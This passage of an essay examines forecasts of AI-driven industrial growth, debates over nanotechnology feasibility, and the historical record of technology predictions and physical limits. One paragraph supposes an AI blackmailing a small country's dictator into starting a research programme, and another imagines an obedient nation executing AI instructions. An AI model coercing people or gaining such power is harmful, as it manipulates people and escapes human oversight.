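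Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder argues that this would matter less than people expect, because workers freed from all the other tasks could do these. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. This assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks. Binder also expects regulation to slow automation, but thinks stopping it altogether would be very hard, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbours.

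Even if every number is right, Binder has calculated a maximum rather than a forecast. Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on a forum and commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder calls his yearly figure conservative because better technology would raise it. But it is the fastest rate any economy could sustain with the methods he assumes, and a real economy might never come near it.

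Estimating the likelihood requires judging whether full automation will happen and whether the models still work in an economy so unlike any that exists. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) warns that predictions of very fast growth extrapolate models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. It defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, a threshold less than a third of the 100 percent needed for yearly doubling. A related review, Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The warning also applies to Binder, because Leontief's steel projection looked only five years ahead and did not involve an economy in which machinery's share had grown 16-fold.

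Binder also does not carry out the last of Epoch's steps. He estimates how fast a solar power system could multiply once developed, but not how long the AIs would take to develop it, apart from allowing for decades of engineering advances. Hanson criticized Drexler for the same omission.

### Experience curves and fruit flies

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also estimate yearly doubling in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note. American manufacturers produced $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital, so they could in theory reproduce their capital in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce that to a year or less. Their agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because they thank him and a colleague for suggesting this approach.

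The other method starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two, at great expense. Allowing for this lengthens the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it again to about one year.

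Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much growth would accelerate using experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it people have made. In most industries, production has to double between one and ten times before the cost halves. They expect the number of robots to double one to five times before robots cost half as much to make and the growth rate doubles.

Outcomes differ greatly across this range. Cutting the doubling time from one year to one week requires a 52-fold speedup. If costs halve with every doubling, that takes 52 times as many robots and about two years. If costs halve with every third doubling, it takes 52^3, or about 140,000, times as many robots and about six years. With five doublings for each halving, the multiple is 380 million. Starting from ten million robots, that would mean about 25 robots on every square metre of land. Davidson and Hadshar roughly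 estimate that doubling times would fall below a day before the Earth ran out of room. At the slow end of their range, this would require the robots to become very small.

The same curves have to hold while costs fall to a fiftieth of their starting level. An experience curve records how costs fell in the past but doesn't provide a design for the cheaper robot. A critic of Binder's parts list, by contrast, can dispute the thickness of a film or the life of a catalyst and recalculate the result.

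Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the eventual limit on how fast robots could copy themselves. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats can double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude from the flies and the experience curves that tiny robots could eventually copy themselves in a few days or weeks.

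They treat this as an upper bound on how fast robots could double. But flies and rats, like algae, give only a lower bound on the fastest possible rate, and only for things that do what those animals do, which doesn't include mining ore or making motors. Humans, the only species that has built a modern economy, take nearly two decades to double even when their population grows exceptionally fast. Nobody would use that as an estimate for robots, but it is hard to say why rats are a better comparison, which is Epoch's worry about such analogies.

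### Putting odds on nanotechnology

When nobody has a design to analyse, forecasters can still try to estimate how much effort a technology might need and how much an AI could supply. Kokotajlo tried this in 2023 in an exchange with a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In a post on laboratory attempts to build with diamond, titotal had guessed that Drexler-style factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Kokotajlo replied that the important question was whether a million superintelligences could develop them in a few years.

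Kokotajlo began by asking whether any arrangement of atoms would work as a general-purpose factory that can copy itself. He put the probability at about 80 percent for a factory made of diamond-like material and 95 percent for one made of any material, provided it was far more versatile than ordinary living things. He then asked whether a galaxy full of superintelligences could build such a factory in a million years if physics permits one, and thought that of course they could. He proposed then reducing the resources to a solar system, then a planet, and finally a million superintelligences with a few years to work.

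The two agreed more than their argument suggested. Both thought the galaxy would almost certainly succeed if the machine was possible. For diamond, titotal's probability was between 0 and 10 percent, because a single unworkable step would ruin the process and some problems had already appeared. With all materials allowed, titotal was more than 95 percent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible, but had no idea how much more impressive.

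Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed about the last reduction. Kokotajlo guessed that a million superintelligences would have about a 50 percent chance within a few years, though only about 5 percent for a factory made of diamond-like material, while titotal still guessed no. In titotal's view, experiments would be the bottleneck, because an AI that relied on people in laboratories would have to work at their pace, and one that wanted automated laboratories would first need people to build them. Kokotajlo answered that people could carry out the AIs' instructions, and that with an obedient nation to help, an automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, and probably no more than a few.

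For titotal, the galaxy was a misleading place to start. It would have a planet covered in laboratories and another stocked with every element, and none of this shows how long it takes to assemble such things on Earth. Kokotajlo thought the difference was only one of degree. He proposed spreading the probability over many orders of magnitude of effort. For example, the first tenfold increase over all research so far might have a 5 percent chance of being enough, the next would get 5 percent of the remaining probability, and so on. After n tenfold increases, the chance of success would be

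P = 1 − 0.95^n

On these figures, a 50 percent chance requires between 13 and 14 tenfold increases. Suppose that people have spent 1,000 working years on the problem, and that each of the million AIs thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person for three years. Together the AIs would do 30 million times as much thinking as people have, which is about 7.5 tenfold increases and gives a 32 percent chance. If experiments are the bottleneck and the AIs can run only 1,000 times as many as people have, the chance is 14 percent. If each tenfold increase had a 10 percent chance of success instead of 5, these figures would rise to 55 and 27 percent. Kokotajlo's 5 percent was only an illustration, but the method shows that the result depends on which input is scarce and how much of it the AIs could get.

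Neither Kokotajlo nor titotal claimed to have evidence for the final numbers. Kokotajlo said he had made his up and suspected titotal of doing the same, and titotal described the estimates as personal guesses. titotal suggested a more realistic scenario, in which an AI blackmails the dictator of a small country into starting a research programme. Someone could then work out what laboratories the country has and how fast the AI could add to them. Kokotajlo liked the idea, but neither had the energy to do the modelling.

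## How past judgements of feasibility turned out

Kokotajlo and titotal admitted that their odds on nanotechnology were guesses. We can check such guesses against how past forecasts turned out. The more often experts have been right when they called a machine impossible, the more weight we should give to sceptics' doubts about the solar-powered factory, and the less it should matter that nobody can name a physical law the factory would break.

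The writer and inventor Arthur C. Clarke thought past judgements of feasibility were usually wrong. Two Fabius Maximus blog posts, *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) and *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), reprint shortened chapters on failed prophecy from his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Clarke's first law is that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something possible, "he is almost certainly right", and when he calls it impossible, "he is very probably wrong". His second is that the only way to find the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them. His third is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic".

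Clarke blames two kinds of mistake. In a "failure of nerve", forecasters have all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a "failure of imagination", they reason well from the facts they have but don't allow for an undiscovered one that would change the answer. He also claims that "anything that is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. This goes further than Bostrom's conjecture, which covers only important basic capabilities. We can use history to test Clarke's first law, though not to settle so broad a claim.

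### Impossibility arguments that failed

In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton attacked the "foolish idea of shooting at the moon" with a calculation. An object needs a speed of 7 miles (about 11 kilometres) a second to escape the Earth's gravity, and at that speed each gram carries 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew of, releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that nitroglycerine could not lift even its own weight to the moon, and declared the proposal "basically impossible".

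Clarke finds two errors in this. The first is judging a rocket fuel by its violence rather than its energy. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases more energy per gram than nitroglycerine does. Correcting this error alone would not have made the rocket look feasible, because even hydrogen and oxygen, among the best fuels available, release only about 3,200 calories per gram of mixture, a fifth of what Bickerton thought necessary. The second, decisive error is assuming that the fuel has to escape too. A rocket can burn its fuel close to the Earth and leave the exhaust behind, so ten grams of nitroglycerine hold enough energy to send one gram to the Moon. Fabius Maximus adds that Bickerton was discussing a gun, but a gun also leaves its explosive behind.

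The Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell made a subtler mistake in 1941. He calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. Clarke puts the correct figure for the technology of 1962 at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he chose a wasteful route and assumed such gentle acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity. The weight of a rocket grows exponentially with the total change of speed it has to make, so with the same fuel, overestimating that change by a factor of 2.8 turns one ton into a million. Even Clarke was too pessimistic. In 1969, Apollo 11 and its launcher weighed about 2,900 tons at take-off and brought home a capsule of about 5 tons, which is roughly a quarter of a ton at take-off for each pound returned.

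The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying long distances. He allowed that a new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might change this. His essay was attracting attention around the time the Wright brothers flew, in December 1903. They flew without any such discovery, and Clarke concludes that Newcomb did not understand aerodynamics.

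A few years later, William Pickering argued that aeroplanes had no hope of racing against trains with the devices of the day. He reasoned that the power an aeroplane needs rises with the cube of its speed, so if 30 horsepower gives 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour takes about 470 horsepower. This holds for an aeroplane whose shape never changes. But in 1927 Charles Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic in an aeroplane with a 223-horsepower engine and a top speed of about 130 miles an hour. By Pickering's rule, the aeroplane would have needed about 1,000 horsepower to reach that speed.

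In each of these cases, a well-informed contemporary could have found the faulty premise. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia and Robert Goddard in the United States had published the correct analysis of rockets years before Campbell wrote, and Goddard's was easy to obtain. Clarke calls this kind of mistake a failure of nerve. Arguments against the solar-powered factory can be tested by finding the premise they depend on and checking whether anyone has already shown it to be false.

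That test would not have exposed the mistake of Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He knew that a single nuclear reaction could release more energy than the particle that set it off had carried. But experimenters had to fire huge numbers of particles to hit one nucleus, so they used far more energy than they got back. He assumed that every reaction would need a new particle from outside.

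Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and realised that a reaction might supply its own particles. If a neutron split a nucleus and released two more neutrons, those could split two more nuclei, and so on. After 80 doublings, about 10^24 nuclei would split. Splitting that many uranium nuclei releases roughly as much energy as 10,000 tons of TNT.

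Szilard had worked out a mechanism but did not know of any element that behaved this way. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first chain reaction in Chicago four years later. Rutherford was right about every reaction physicists knew in 1933, which is why Clarke calls his mistake a failure of imagination. Someone who ignored Rutherford because experts are often wrong would have been right, but could not have said how to build a reactor or how long it would take.

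People had concluded earlier, on even less evidence, that atomic bombs were possible. Wells (1914) described them in *The World Set Free*, a novel he dedicated to a book about radium. He knew from radioactivity that atoms contain a great deal of energy. He was right that such bombs could be built but wrong about how they would work, since his kept exploding for weeks and did not use chain reactions.

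Clarke's other main example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever know what the stars are made of. The spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they emit or absorb, proved him wrong within about 25 years. Joseph Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, but nobody yet knew that chemical elements caused them. Clarke says that no one could have imagined the spectroscope, but the crucial observation had already been made, so the case falls somewhere between his two kinds of failure.

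### Two forecasts that started from physics

Calculations from physics could also succeed. In 1903, according to Epoch AI, Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and used it to argue that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, but gunpowder could not. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. Each small amount of fuel adds a speed equal to the exhaust speed times that fuel's share of the rocket's current mass. Adding up all these gains gives

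Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁), or m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/v)

Here Δv is the total change in speed, v is the exhaust's speed relative to the rocket, m₀ is the mass at take-off and m₁ is the mass left when the fuel is used up.

An object in a low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second. Gravity and air resistance on the way up take away roughly another 1.6, so a rocket has to supply about 9.4. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the ratio of the rocket's mass with propellant to its mass without is e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5. Simple gunpowder rockets have an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre a second, which makes the ratio e^9.4, or about 12,000.

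Real rockets also need tanks and engines, which they can drop in stages as the tanks empty. If tanks and engines make up a tenth of each stage's mass, a two-stage hydrogen rocket needs a take-off mass of about 14 tons for every ton it puts into orbit. A ten-stage gunpowder rocket needs about 81,000 tons, not much less than the mass of a large aircraft carrier. The gunpowder rocket is physically possible, but nobody would call it a feasible way to launch a satellite.

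The result depends on the exhaust speed, not on whether the fuel is solid. Later solid fuels reached about 2.6 kilometres a second, which lowers the basic ratio from 12,000 to about 37. In 1961 the American Scout rocket put a satellite into orbit on solid fuel alone. Applying Tsiolkovsky's conclusion about gunpowder to all solid fuels would have been the same kind of mistake as Bickerton's.

Clarke himself made a successful forecast of this type in 1945, when he proposed in the magazine *Wireless World* that satellites could relay radio signals around the world. Times Higher Education's *Space-age Odysseus* quotes him calling the paper "the most important thing I ever wrote". Satellites in higher orbits take longer to go round, and at about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth, so the satellite stays above the same spot. From there its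 signals can reach about 42 percent of the Earth's surface, and three such satellites can cover everything except the regions near the poles.

The first satellite of this kind reached its position in 1964, 19 years after the paper. Clarke had expected people to live on his relay stations, partly because the radio valves of the 1940s burned out and someone would have to replace them. Transistors made the crew unnecessary. Like Feynman's storage estimate, Clarke's calculation held up because it concerned what physics permits and did not depend on the details of the equipment.

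Neither calculation showed when the machine would be built. Tsiolkovsky's equation doesn't account for the time needed to solve engineering problems such as pumping liquid oxygen into a combustion chamber, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years after he published it.

### Machines that never came, or that few people wanted

Optimists have made plenty of mistakes too, some because they underestimated how hard a problem was. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes a 1960 prediction in which Clarke imagines fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century.

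In 2026 no power station sells electricity from fusion. The closest approach to Bhabha's prediction came in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. Later shots have released more, but the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. The managers of ITER, a large international reactor under construction in France, announced in 2024 that it would not use the fuel mixture intended for power plants until 2039.

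The Sun has always been an existence proof for fusion, and people have been able to set off fusion in bombs since 1952. But the centre of the Sun produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap. The Sun shines brightly only because it is so big. A fusion power station would have to produce far more heat per cubic metre without exploding. Inferring from the Sun that fusion power must be near overlooks both requirements. Similarly, the existence of algae does not show that a diamond factory could double every hour.

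Other machines worked, at least in part, but cost too much or had too few uses. *Futurism's Track Record* distinguishes what is feasible, and even what engineers have prototyped, from what will be commercially viable or popular. The United States spent 15 years and about $1 billion on nuclear-powered aircraft. Engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor on the ground, and a bomber carried a working reactor on dozens of flights, though the reactor did not power it. But the crew's shielding was very heavy, and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. Missiles and mid-air refuelling had also removed most of the military need by the time President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961.

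The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 of them in the 1960s, but only 14 entered service, because they used a great deal of fuel per passenger and their sonic booms kept them from flying fast over land. Some people had correctly said that such an aircraft was possible, but the expectation that everyone would travel in one was wrong. An AI with very cheap labour might build things that no airline could afford, but it would still have to choose between uses for its energy and materials. A forecast that it will build a particular machine should therefore include some reason to think it would choose to build it.

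The mathematician John von Neumann overestimated how well people would be able to control the weather. In a 1955 essay for *Fortune* magazine, he expected people to intervene in the atmosphere on a large scale within a few decades. He hoped that computers would find moments when a small push could steer the weather. The atmosphere does amplify small pushes, as he thought, but it also amplifies unplanned disturbances. To choose the right push, an operator would have to predict the weather with and without it, and small errors in such predictions soon become large ones. Pilots have been dropping silver iodide into clouds since the 1940s and can get somewhat more rain or snow out of some of them. Industry has warmed the whole planet, a possibility that von Neumann raised in the same essay. In both cases people have influenced the atmosphere without being able to control it, so a claim about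 what an AI could do to any complicated system needs to specify whether the AI could control the system or only influence it.

### Counting hits and misses

Individual cases can show why forecasts fail, but finding out how often they fail requires collecting forecasts without knowing which came true and then scoring all of them.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular field made no difference, so the study doesn't support deferring to experts. It doesn't support Clarke's law either. If distinguished experts were usually wrong to dismiss new technology, as the law says, one would expect predictions of no change to do worse than predictions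 of change, but the two were about equally accurate. This is an imperfect test of the law, since someone can expect no change without thinking that change is impossible.

The best-known test of a single set of forecasts concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge the list. Each judge scored every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") through 3 ("Not Yet") to 5 ("What?", short for "What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*).

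About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The rule is fairly strict, because a forecast fails if seven judges give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, but some that passed were very broad, such as "pervasive business use of computers". Accuracy also varied greatly by subject. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, so the rest must have averaged below 45 percent.

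The four forecasts with the worst scores failed for different reasons. Two were about human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. Some mammals hibernate, so it is physically possible for a warm-blooded animal, but nobody has worked out how to do it safely in people. Another was about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. American and Soviet engineers had already dug large craters this way in the 1960s, but few people were willing to accept the fallout. The last was about missile defence that would be both inexpensive and reasonably effective, where the difficulty is mostly keeping the cost down. None of the four conflicts with physical law. A score of 45 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often forecasters are wrong about feasibility, because a forecast also fails if the technology is late, expensive or unwanted.

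Kahn and Wiener's confidence was a clearer failure. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept even bets, give or take a factor of five. Those odds correspond to probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent, so they must have thought the first 100 were more likely than that. Muehlhauser notes that untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of their answers to general knowledge questions are typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time, which is far better than Kahn and Wiener did.

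Karnofsky, who was a co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know about forecasters who were not famous for being right, so he asked Arb Research to score predictions in the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. In about eight weeks, Arb searched roughly a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, which included near misses. The table gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column is a recalculation from the same counts that treats every ambiguous prediction as wrong.

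| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right, without ambiguous cases | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all did better on predictions about what technology would be able to do than on predictions about its effect on the economy or culture. On the more generous method, Asimov got 73 percent of the technology predictions right, Clarke 51 percent and Heinlein 41 percent. This fits Wise's finding that people predict technology better than its effects. Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people thought at the time. Asimov got 10 of his 21 difficult predictions right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein only 1 of 17.

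Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine", given how little effort the three seem to have put into their predictions. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents. One of Clarke's misses was his 1949 prediction that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Two American landers had reached Mars by then, which showed that robots could explore it, but he had expected far more of them.

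Karnofsky has a stake in the answer, because he argues that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics have replied that nobody can predict that far ahead. His conclusion also depends on how generously the predictions are scored. Most of them had no clear date, so Arb usually used the same writer's average. A prediction that something "may well" happen is hard to count as right or wrong, and a strict judge would leave it out.

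The choice of method matters even more for the long list of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999. Karnofsky reports that volunteers found about as many true as false among those for 2009, but that 52 percent of their verdicts on the predictions for 2019 were flatly "false". The second figure pools the verdicts of volunteers who each chose which predictions to rate. Averaging the ratings for each prediction instead leaves only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 plainly true. Kurzweil had usually assumed that exponential progress in computing would continue and spread to other fields. In a 2001 essay, for example, he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, but actual gains have never come close to that rate.

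Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a more recent trial in which language models found and scored the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions on different attempts. A later model was more consistent, and in a representative run it found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found. It gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb, and the models generally scored more harshly where they disagreed with Arb. The trial was small, but it suggests that even the number of predictions in a text depends on who counts them. A difference of ten percentage points between two forecasters may therefore mean very little.

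### Why lists of famous errors favour optimists

Most people know the history of forecasting from lists of failed predictions. The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016), for example, begins with someone in 1903 dismissing the car as "only a novelty". Such lists make scepticism look foolish, largely because sceptics are much easier to prove wrong than optimists.

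Building a working machine refutes the claim that it is impossible, but no number of failures refutes the claim that it is possible, since the next attempt might succeed. The Wrights showed in one morning that a powered aeroplane could fly. Seventy years of disappointing fusion experiments have shown that Bhabha was wrong about when a fusion power station would arrive, but not that he was wrong to think one possible. So over time mistaken sceptics become famous, while mistaken optimists can keep expecting a later attempt to succeed.

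A hypothetical example shows how remembering only famous mistakes can make experts seem less reliable than they were. Suppose experts assess 1,000 proposed machines, of which 100 would work. They call 30 of the workable machines and 855 of the 900 unworkable ones impossible, so about 97 percent of their "impossible" verdicts are correct. A century later, inventors have built all 100 workable machines. The history books record the 30 mistaken rejections but leave out the 855 correct ones. They also leave out the 45 unworkable machines that the experts called possible, because somebody may still be trying to build them.

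A test of Clarke's law must also count correct rejections. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one in the 250 years since. It also stopped examining solutions to three ancient geometrical problems, such as constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Mathematicians later proved all three impossible. The academicians were right, although they were distinguished and many of them were elderly. They had good reasons to reject perpetual motion, including the long failure of every known design and the principles of mechanics. The principles were the stronger reason because they rule out every mechanical design at once, as in Deutsch's example.

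Lists of past forecasts can also make readers too pessimistic about technology. *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* describes *The Future That Never Was*, a project in which the writer Gregory Benford and the magazine *Popular Mechanics* looked back at the magazine's forecasts from 1902 to 1969. Someone who knew only the project's title would expect new technology to disappoint. An optimistic forecast is hard to prove wrong if it has no date, because the technology may still arrive, but a forecast for the year 2000 can fail on 1 January 2001.

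In 1936 the journal *Nature* reviewed a book on rockets whose author reminded readers that people had once thought aeroplanes impossible. The reviewer, Richard van der Riet Woolley, called the comparison misleading and dismissed space travel as "essentially impracticable", according to Fabius Maximus. Woolley was wrong about space travel, but he was right that a mistake about aeroplanes proves nothing about rockets. A reader in 1936 would have learned far more about rockets from Tsiolkovsky's equation than from Newcomb's scepticism about aeroplanes. Likewise, past mistakes are a reason to check a sceptic's argument about AI carefully, but they don't show which premise is false.

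### Wrong about the machine or wrong about the date

Many of the famous errors were about when something would become feasible. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". Clarke treats this as part of the greatest failure of nerve in history, but Bush said only that nobody yet knew how to build one and that it would take a very long time. The Soviet Union flew its first intercontinental missile in August 1957, less than 12 years later. Whether that counts as "many years" is debatable. Bush also advised the senators to leave such weapons out of their thinking, which was a mistake even if his timing was roughly right.

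Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had made a similar point earlier that year. He calculated that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 percent fuel and would carry a negligible payload. He was right about the proportions. The Soviet missile weighed about 280 tons and carried a warhead of only a few tons, but that was enough for a nuclear weapon. Cherwell's listeners did not know how much damage a small payload would soon be able to do, so they concluded that the rocket would be useless.

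Delays can also have little to do with technical difficulty. A dozen years after Charles Babbage died in 1871, his biographer wrote that Babbage's mechanical computer would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever. Clarke thinks the machine tools of the time were too crude to make the parts. But in 1991 the Science Museum in London built a working calculating section of one of Babbage's simpler machines, the second Difference Engine, to the precision that engineers of his day could achieve. So physics permitted at least that machine, and the workshops of the time could probably have produced it, but Babbage could not get it built. He had quarrelled with his engineer, and the government stopped paying after it had spent £17,000.

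Forecasters have expected technologies both too early and too late. Wells admitted in a later preface to *The World Set Free* that he tended to be "a slow prophet", since the military aeroplane had arrived about twenty years before he expected it. Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" nine years before the first reactor ran. Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, but seven have passed without it. Someone reading each forecast when it appeared could not have told from the physics alone whether the technology would arrive earlier or later than predicted.

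Historical delays are difficult to apply to an AI. *Futurism's Track Record* recommends looking at trends in the many inputs to innovation, not only at the number of years that pass. Years were a reasonable stand-in for effort when the number of researchers changed slowly, but they would not be for a million fast AIs. To use the 54 years between Tsiolkovsky's equation and the first satellite as a guide, a forecaster would need to know how much of that time went on thinking and how much on casting metal, testing engines and persuading governments to pay.

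## How near machines and organisms come to physical limits

Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the least a rocket can weigh, but it does not show how close real rockets will come to that minimum. Physical limits are a fair guide to what an advanced AI could eventually build only if mature technologies usually end up near them, and even then they do not show how soon the AI could build it. Organisms matter too, because if evolution has already brought cells close to the limits, an AI has less to gain by replacing them with machines.

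Drexler's First Law, as quoted in Edge's *Drexler's Law*, is optimistic: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." Any improvement moves a technology toward its limit, so a useful test of the law must measure how close technologies have come and how long they took. His Second Law is that a technology approaching those limits must build with atomic precision.

### Six limits

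For each limit, the table shows the best performance when the limit was derived and the best in recent years. Most of the older figures are approximate, and the one for computers in 1961 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

| Technology | Limit | Derived | Best then | Best by 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat engines (Carnot) | about 85% of the heat, for gas at 1,600°C | 1824 | 4% | 64% |
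| Wind turbine rotors (Betz) | 59.3% of the wind's energy | 1920 | 20% | 50% |
| Solar cells with one light-absorbing material (Shockley–Queisser) | about 33% of the sunlight | 1961 | 14% | 29% |
| Error-correcting codes (Shannon) | minimum signal power | 1948 | 9 times the minimum | 1.01 times, in simulation |
| Computer logic (Landauer) | 3 × 10^-21 joules to erase one bit | 1961 | 10^12 times the minimum | 10^5 times |
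| Steel wire (theoretical strength) | about 20 gigapascals (GPa) | 1920s | 2 GPa | 7 GPa, in very fine wire |

The French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the share of heat an engine can turn into work depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. In modern terms, the largest possible share is

1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 150°C and surroundings at 15°C give a limit of about 32 percent, so the best engines of 1824 reached an eighth of what was possible for them. A modern gas turbine, whose exhaust heat drives a second, steam turbine, burns its fuel at around 1,600°C and reaches three quarters of a limit of 85 percent. Efficiency has risen sixteenfold. A factor of about 2.6 came from hotter gas, which raised the limit itself, and a factor of about 6 from wasting less of what the limit allows. Someone who took 32 percent as the final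 limit for heat engines in 1824 would have been wrong by a factor of two.

Albert Betz, a German physicist who shares a surname with the philosopher of possibility, considered how much energy a rotor can take from the wind. A rotor that took all of it would stop the air, and no more could get through. If the rotor slows the wind to a fraction b of its original speed, it captures

½(1 + b)(1 − b²)

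of the energy. This is largest when b is one third, which gives 16/27, or 59.3 percent. Friction and the air that slips around the blade tips take away some of this, but the best rotors still capture about five sixths of the maximum.

In a solar cell, light with too little energy to free an electron passes through, and any energy beyond what is needed becomes heat. William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest efficiency that these losses allow in a cell with one absorbing material. Gallium arsenide cells now reach about seven-eighths of that limit. Engineers have exceeded it by stacking two materials that absorb different colours, and stacked cells of silicon and perovskite reached nearly 35 percent efficiency in 2025.

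Chips are much further from the limit found by Rolf Landauer, who showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An H100 chip drawing 700 watts performs up to about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum. Each operation involves thousands of simpler logic steps, so a single step uses roughly 10^5 times the minimum. If the average pace since 1961 continued, engineers would close the remaining gap in about 46 years, but progress has slowed. Ordinary chips will also have to stop well short of the limit, because a switch that used so little energy would constantly flip by accident. In 2012 physicists erased a bit, stored in the position of a tiny bead in water, using close to the minimum energy, but it took tens of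 seconds. A computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit.

Materials fall short for a different reason. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, makes a rough estimate of the pressure that would crush diamond by dividing the energy of a carbon bond by the cube of its length:

6 × 10^-19 J ÷ (1.54 × 10^-10 m)³ ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 Pa, or 160 GPa

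A microscopic flake of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, withstood about 130 GPa of tension in a 2008 experiment, so the estimate is reasonable for flawless carbon. The strongest commercial carbon fibre breaks at about 8 GPa. In 1921, the British engineer A. A. Griffith explained why real materials are weaker than flawless ones. Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack, and his formula implies that a surface crack one micron deep would make diamond break at about 2 GPa. Large objects nearly always contain such cracks, but a machine one micron wide has no room for one. This supports Drexler's case for tiny machines but not his estimate for spacecraft.

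These cases mostly contradict the Second Law. Wind turbines and power stations came close to their limits with ordinary manufacturing. Atomic precision matters most where a single misplaced atom can do harm, as in very small switches and very strong materials.

### A limit that took 45 years to approach

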